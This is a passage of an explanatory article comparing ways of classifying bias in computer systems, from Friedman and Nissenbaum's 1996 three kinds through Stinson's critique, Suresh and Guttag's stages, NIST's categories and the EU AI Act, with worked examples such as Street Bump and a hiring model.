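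These methods have limits. Scoring every possible reply is practical only when replies are very short, and a number that predicts a model's choices may not cause them. The methods also require access to the model's internals. Researchers can download Llama and Gemma, but Bai and colleagues relied on prompts because they could not inspect GPT-4's internals.

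## Objections to the three kinds and later classifications

Preexisting, technical and emergent bias are hard to tell apart in a language model, and some critics attribute this to the classification itself. Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, calls the 1996 classification a good starting point but too coarse for current debates.

### Time, place and a miscellany

Stinson, a philosopher at Queen's University in Canada, notes that time partly defines two of the kinds. Preexisting bias usually comes before the system, and emergent bias usually appears after the system's design is complete. Technical bias is instead defined by where it lies, in the machinery or in someone's solution to a technical problem. Stinson calls it "more of a hodge-podge of examples" because it includes small screens, misused random numbers and poor formalizations of vague concepts. Because the scheme sorts some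 biases by when they arise and others by where they lie, the same bias can easily fit two kinds.

Friedman and Nissenbaum could answer the objection about timing. They classify bias by its source and say only that preexisting bias *usually* exists before the system, so timing is evidence of which kind a bias is but doesn't determine it.

The complaint about technical bias is harder to answer, because the subtypes have little in common apart from not coming from prejudice. A designer who learns that a fault is "technical" still has to know its subtype before she can tell whether to enlarge a screen or replace a random number generator.

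### Potholes and smartphones

Stinson gives Street Bump as an example of a case that falls under several kinds of bias. The app used a phone's motion sensor to detect when a car hit a bump, then reported the location to a central system for allocating road repairs. It was meant to distribute repairs more fairly, but Kate Crawford pointed out in 2013 that smartphones were much more common in wealthier neighbourhoods.

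Suppose a richer and a poorer district have 100 potholes each, and 20 cars a day drive over each pothole. Half the cars in the richer district carry a phone running the app, but only a tenth of those in the poorer district do. Each pothole then gets about ten reports a day in the richer district and about two in the poorer one. If the city repairs the most-reported potholes first, it will fix nearly all of those in the richer district before it starts on those in the poorer one.

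This could be preexisting bias, because phone ownership was unequal before the app existed. It could be technical, because the app depends on hardware that only certain phones have. Or it could be emergent, because the designers expected users to have something that many residents lacked. Stinson concludes that "it is hard to say" which kind it is.

But the city doesn't have to choose. Each label points to something it could change:

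- To get round the unequal ownership of phones, it could put phones on refuse trucks, which visit every street.
- To correct the technical fault, it could count potholes instead of reports. If phones are spread at random among the cars, the chance that at least one phone passes over a given pothole in the poorer district each day is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. Nearly all the potholes there would be on the list within two days.
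- To catch a mismatch with its users, it could check which districts the reports come from once people start using the app.

"Emergent" is the weakest of the three labels. The residents the repairs were meant for had always included drivers without smartphones, so this bias counts as technical for the same reason as the bias in the American voting cards.

Friedman and Nissenbaum classified biases by source in 1996, and one unfair result can have several sources, as the health-care risk score did. This overlap would be a problem for counting the biases of each kind, because the same bias would be counted twice. But Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted to help people find and repair biases and did not attempt such a count. A label that fits only part of a case can still be useful for finding and repairing a bias.

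In a later scheme, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, give Street Bump the single label of sampling bias, which means that the data contain too much or too little about some part of the population. This label is correct and tidier, but the city can learn from it only that poorer drivers are missing from the data, not why.

### Who is responsible, and where the bias lies

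Stinson also objects to a newer habit of blaming biased people, biased data or biased algorithms. This mixes the question of where the fault lies with the question of whether anyone acted badly. A fault in the data, for example, doesn't show whether the people who gathered it acted badly. Stinson would put the two questions on separate axes.

The *location* axis records the stage of the work at which the bias lies: choosing the problem, collecting data, designing the algorithm, building the model or using it. The *responsibility* axis records what people knew or should have known. Some discriminate on purpose, such as a person who redraws election districts to disenfranchise voters. Stinson borrows two other categories from the philosopher Heather Douglas: people are reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they are unaware of a risk they ought to have noticed.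 Stinson treats the case of Street Bump's makers as an accident.

Sometimes no individual is at fault for a bias. Face-recognition datasets have contained few black women, which Stinson attributes partly to the lack of diversity in computer science departments and to where research opportunities are. Bias can also come from negligence, as in a 2016 paper by Wu and Zhang, who trained a program to detect "criminality" in photographs of faces. The program labelled non-convicts as convicts more than half the time. The bias was in the choice of problem, and Stinson thinks Wu and Zhang should have seen the danger from the history of eugenics.

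Under the 1996 scheme, nobody could classify Apollo's preference for connections on one airline without knowing why United had chosen it. On Stinson's two axes, the bias is located in the ranking rule whatever United's motive was, and only responsibility depends on the motive. An investigator could therefore describe the fault, and a regulator could order its repair, before anybody knew the motive.

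However, the axes omit the source of a bias, which a fuller description might include. "Data collection, by accident" describes Street Bump without mentioning that some districts are poorer than others, which is the first thing a city would need to know. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) goes further and tags each bias on four scales: its source, the stage of modelling, the factor in the model and the type of evidence for it. For example, it lists "human subjectivity" as the source of "framing bias", in which the wording of a prompt steers a model towards one view of a topic.

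### Whether an algorithm can be biased

Stinson mainly disputes the claim that algorithms themselves are never biased. In June 2020, a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased", and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

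Whether an algorithm can be biased depends on what "algorithm" means. Few people deny that a whole hiring system can be biased, but nobody thinks this of a basic operation such as addition. Stinson uses the word for something in between, a set of rules for a particular task. Under this definition, the same rules may be fair for one task and unfair for another.

In the 2020–21 school year, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order but were slow to hire enough teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. The list of names contained no errors, so correcting the data would not have prevented the delay. Stinson once supervised an exam in a room of about 80 students with surnames beginning with Z, all but one of them Asian. That sorting harmed nobody, because the room had the same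 lighting and desks as the others.

The grades that provoked the slogan are a less obvious case. After the 2020 exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to bring them into line with earlier years. It relied so heavily on each school's past results that it could not predict an A*, the top grade, for anyone at a school where no pupil had ever earned one. The records were complete, and Stinson considers exam results arguably less biased than teachers' grades. The unfairness came from letting a school's past results limit an individual pupil's grade.

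Stinson also cites k-means, a common method for sorting data into clusters, which can neglect a small group even when the data are artificial and contain no errors. Placing two clinics along a road is a simple version of the problem. Suppose that 100 households live at kilometre 0, 100 at kilometre 10 and 20 at kilometre 25. The total distance to the nearest clinic is smallest, at 300 kilometres, when the clinics are at kilometres 0 and 10, but the 20 remote households travel all of it. Placing the clinics at kilometres 5 and 25 would give the remote households their own clinic but raise the total to 1,000 kilometres.

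The choice of what to minimise determines who is worse off, even when the data are accurate. It is less clear that the first plan is unfair, because it leaves 20 households 15 kilometres from a clinic, whereas the second would leave 200 households 5 kilometres away. The MIT time-sharing system raised the same difficulty.

Stinson is right about Toronto and the school grades, and both examples support the older scheme. "Bias in Computer Systems" had already described an alphabetical queue on a runway as technical bias, which people who speak only of biased data have no name for.

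### Emergent bias and learning from users

Other writers think the idea of emergent bias has become more useful over time. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*UCLA Law Review*, 2019), the legal scholar Sonia Katyal writes that it "almost perfectly captures the risks inherent in machine learning". She argues that preexisting and technical biases can merge in a learned system and produce changing results that disadvantage particular groups.

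Some of her examples support this well. Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names more common among black Americans tended to bring up advertisements for arrest records, while searches for names more common among white Americans did not. This bias may have come from use, if users clicked on such advertisements more often after searching for a black name and the system learned to show more of them.

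In another study, an advertisement for technical and scientific jobs appeared 20 per cent more often to men than to women, although the advertiser wanted it to reach both equally. Women who saw it were more likely than men to click on it. The researchers' explanation was that young women are the most expensive audience to advertise to, so other companies outbid the job advertisement. Nobody could have found this bias by reading the advertisement or its settings.

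Yet combining two biases does not by itself make the result emergent. A model that a company trains once, on records of prejudiced decisions, is biased on its first day of use and stays that way. Katyal's description fits systems that keep learning from their users. Dobbe and colleagues also apply the term to such systems when they interpret emergent bias as feedback.

### What the later schemes divide

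*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* classifies biases by type and source, and then by whether they need a response. Some are neutral or unobjectionable. Developers can compensate for others by adjusting the algorithm. The rest require an adjustment by the person or machine that uses the results. The 1996 paper's definition includes only unfair biases, so it did not need to separate out the unobjectionable ones.

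The computer scientists Harini Suresh and John Guttag divide the process of building a learned system into stages. They listed six sources of harm in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019) and added a seventh, learning bias, in the 2021 revision, *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust | Text links "nurse" with women |
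| Representation | The data contain too little about some people | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a large image collection, came from the United States and 1% from China |
| Measurement | A stand-in works less well for some groups | Managers watch one factory more closely and so record more errors there |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups that need different ones | A general program takes a local rapper's lyrics for threats |
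| Learning | The training method widens a gap | A model shrunk to save space keeps mainly the commonest patterns |
| Evaluation | The test data do not resemble the users | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common sets of test faces |
| Deployment | People use the system for something else | Courts use a score for the risk of reoffending to decide the length of a sentence |

Suresh and Guttag suggest that preexisting bias might correspond to their historical bias when it consists of social stereotypes reflected in data. Their deployment bias resembles the 1996 paper's mismatch between a system and its users. Their other five kinds mostly subdivide what Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called technical bias, so the scheme addresses Stinson's complaint about the hodge-podge, but only for learned systems. It has no obvious place for bias caused by a small screen, or by an airline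 that orders a penalty for its competitors' flights.

Mehrabi and colleagues published another widely cited survey in 2021. According to Suresh and Guttag, the survey groups biases by how they interact with the data, the algorithm or the user. This grouping suits a loop in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm affects users, and users produce more data.

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical guidance, divided bias into three broad categories. *Systemic* bias comes from the practices of institutions, *statistical and computational* bias from data and calculation, and *human* bias from the way people think. Systemic and human bias roughly match the societal and individual biases that the 1996 paper grouped together as preexisting bias. But NIST's human bias also covers the people who read a system's output, and NIST has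 no separate category for bias that appears only in use.

### One hiring model under three schemes

Suppose a company trains a model to rank job applicants, using records of 500 men and 500 equally qualified women who applied in the past. Managers hired 100 of the men and 50 of the women, and the model learns to predict whether they hired each applicant. The model doesn't receive the applicant's sex, but other details can indicate it, such as membership of a women's football team or a career break to look after children.

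The model will tend to rank women lower because managers hired them half as often. The table shows where this fault and three others fit most naturally.

| Fault | 1996 kind | Suresh and Guttag | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers hired women half as often as equally qualified men | Preexisting | Historical or measurement | Systemic or human |
| The records include few people over 50, so their scores are unreliable | Technical | Representation | Statistical |
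| The company later uses the model to choose apprentices | Emergent | Deployment | Statistical |
| Recruiters treat a low score as final, though the designers expected them to review it | Emergent | Deployment | Human |

The scheme based on stages is the most useful to engineers. Suresh and Guttag describe a developer who notices that his hiring model rarely recommends women and collects more women's records, but nothing changes. The same would happen here if the company doubled the women's records to 1,000 and the same managers had made the decisions. The records would show 100 hires, which is still 10 per cent. More records could help the applicants over 50, because the model was trained on too few people like them.

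But finer categories haven't removed the overlap. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds two sources to the seven and classes Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, which penalised women, as historical bias, because the data accurately reflected an unjust world. Suresh and Guttag instead treat human ratings of applicants as a possible source of measurement bias, because the ratings are a stand-in for ability. Both classifications can be right, since records that accurately show whom managers hired can still be a poor measure of who could do the job.

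The choice of label affects the remedy. Someone who sees the bias as historical may give women's successful applications more weight in training, while someone who treats it as a measurement problem will look for a better target, such as later performance at work. That target could also be biased. Katyal repeats an example from Crawford and Meredith Whittaker of promotion data from an industry that systematically promoted men. A model trained to predict career success from such data would learn the prejudice of the managers who decided promotions.

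The 1996 scheme is less useful for deciding which stage to change, but it draws attention to the managers. It prompts investigators to ask whether the prejudice was one person's or the whole company's, and whether the client wants it removed. If the client is content with the old pattern of hiring, a better target will achieve little. NIST's categories also cover the company's practices and the recruiters' habits as well as the data, but they are too broad to distinguish a manager's prejudice from a recruiter's excessive trust in a score, which need different remedies.

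All three schemes can accommodate feedback, but none has a main heading for it. Katyal recounts Cathy O'Neil's story of Kyle Behm, a student who took time off for treatment for bipolar disorder and was then turned down for one job after another because of a personality test. O'Neil contrasts his case with basketball, where a team that rejects a future star will see him play elsewhere and can correct its model. An employer that rejects a good applicant for a low-paid job will probably never hear of him again. If the company in the example retrains its model on its own recent hires, it will have no evidence about the women it turned away.

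### Bias in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classifies most hiring software as high-risk. Its preamble distinguishes biases inherent in data, especially historical data, from biases that arise when systems operate in the real world. This distinction is similar to the one between the 1996 kinds, though the Act doesn't use their names.

Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. Developers must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must suit the setting where people will use the system, which would be relevant if the company's model were sold for choosing apprentices.

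Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will feed into later operation. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

*From Bias to Accountability* (Matuszczyk, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) connects types of bias in systems that use geographical data with provisions of the Act. For example, it links representation bias to Article 10, which requires representative data. Such matching is easier with a scheme based on stages, since the Act's duties also apply to data, testing and oversight. The Act addresses a client's prejudice only indirectly, through the data and the results.

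The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its original timetable applied these requirements to hiring systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The deadline for employers' software may therefore be later than August 2026. NIST's guidance is voluntary, so it has no compliance date.

### The 1996 kinds in 2025 and 2026

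Researchers still use the three kinds, often to introduce the subject before turning to narrower categories. Ghosh and Wilson credit Friedman and Nissenbaum as the first to explicitly address bias in computer systems. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) concerns people who ask language models whether they have attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It traces its idea of systematic bias to Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 paper and adopts their claim that designers and evaluators need to understand where a bias comes from before they can reduce the harm.

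Matuszczyk and colleagues also begin with preexisting, technical and emergent bias, but organise their evidence under representation, aggregation and algorithmic bias. In one of their cases, Masinde and colleagues audited data that sorted houses in Malawi into three categories for assessing disaster risk. Some types of house in each category were much less durable than others, and the coarse grouping most disadvantaged people in the weakest houses. Matuszczyk and colleagues call this aggregation bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have classed it as technical bias, because someone had divided a continuous quality into steps.
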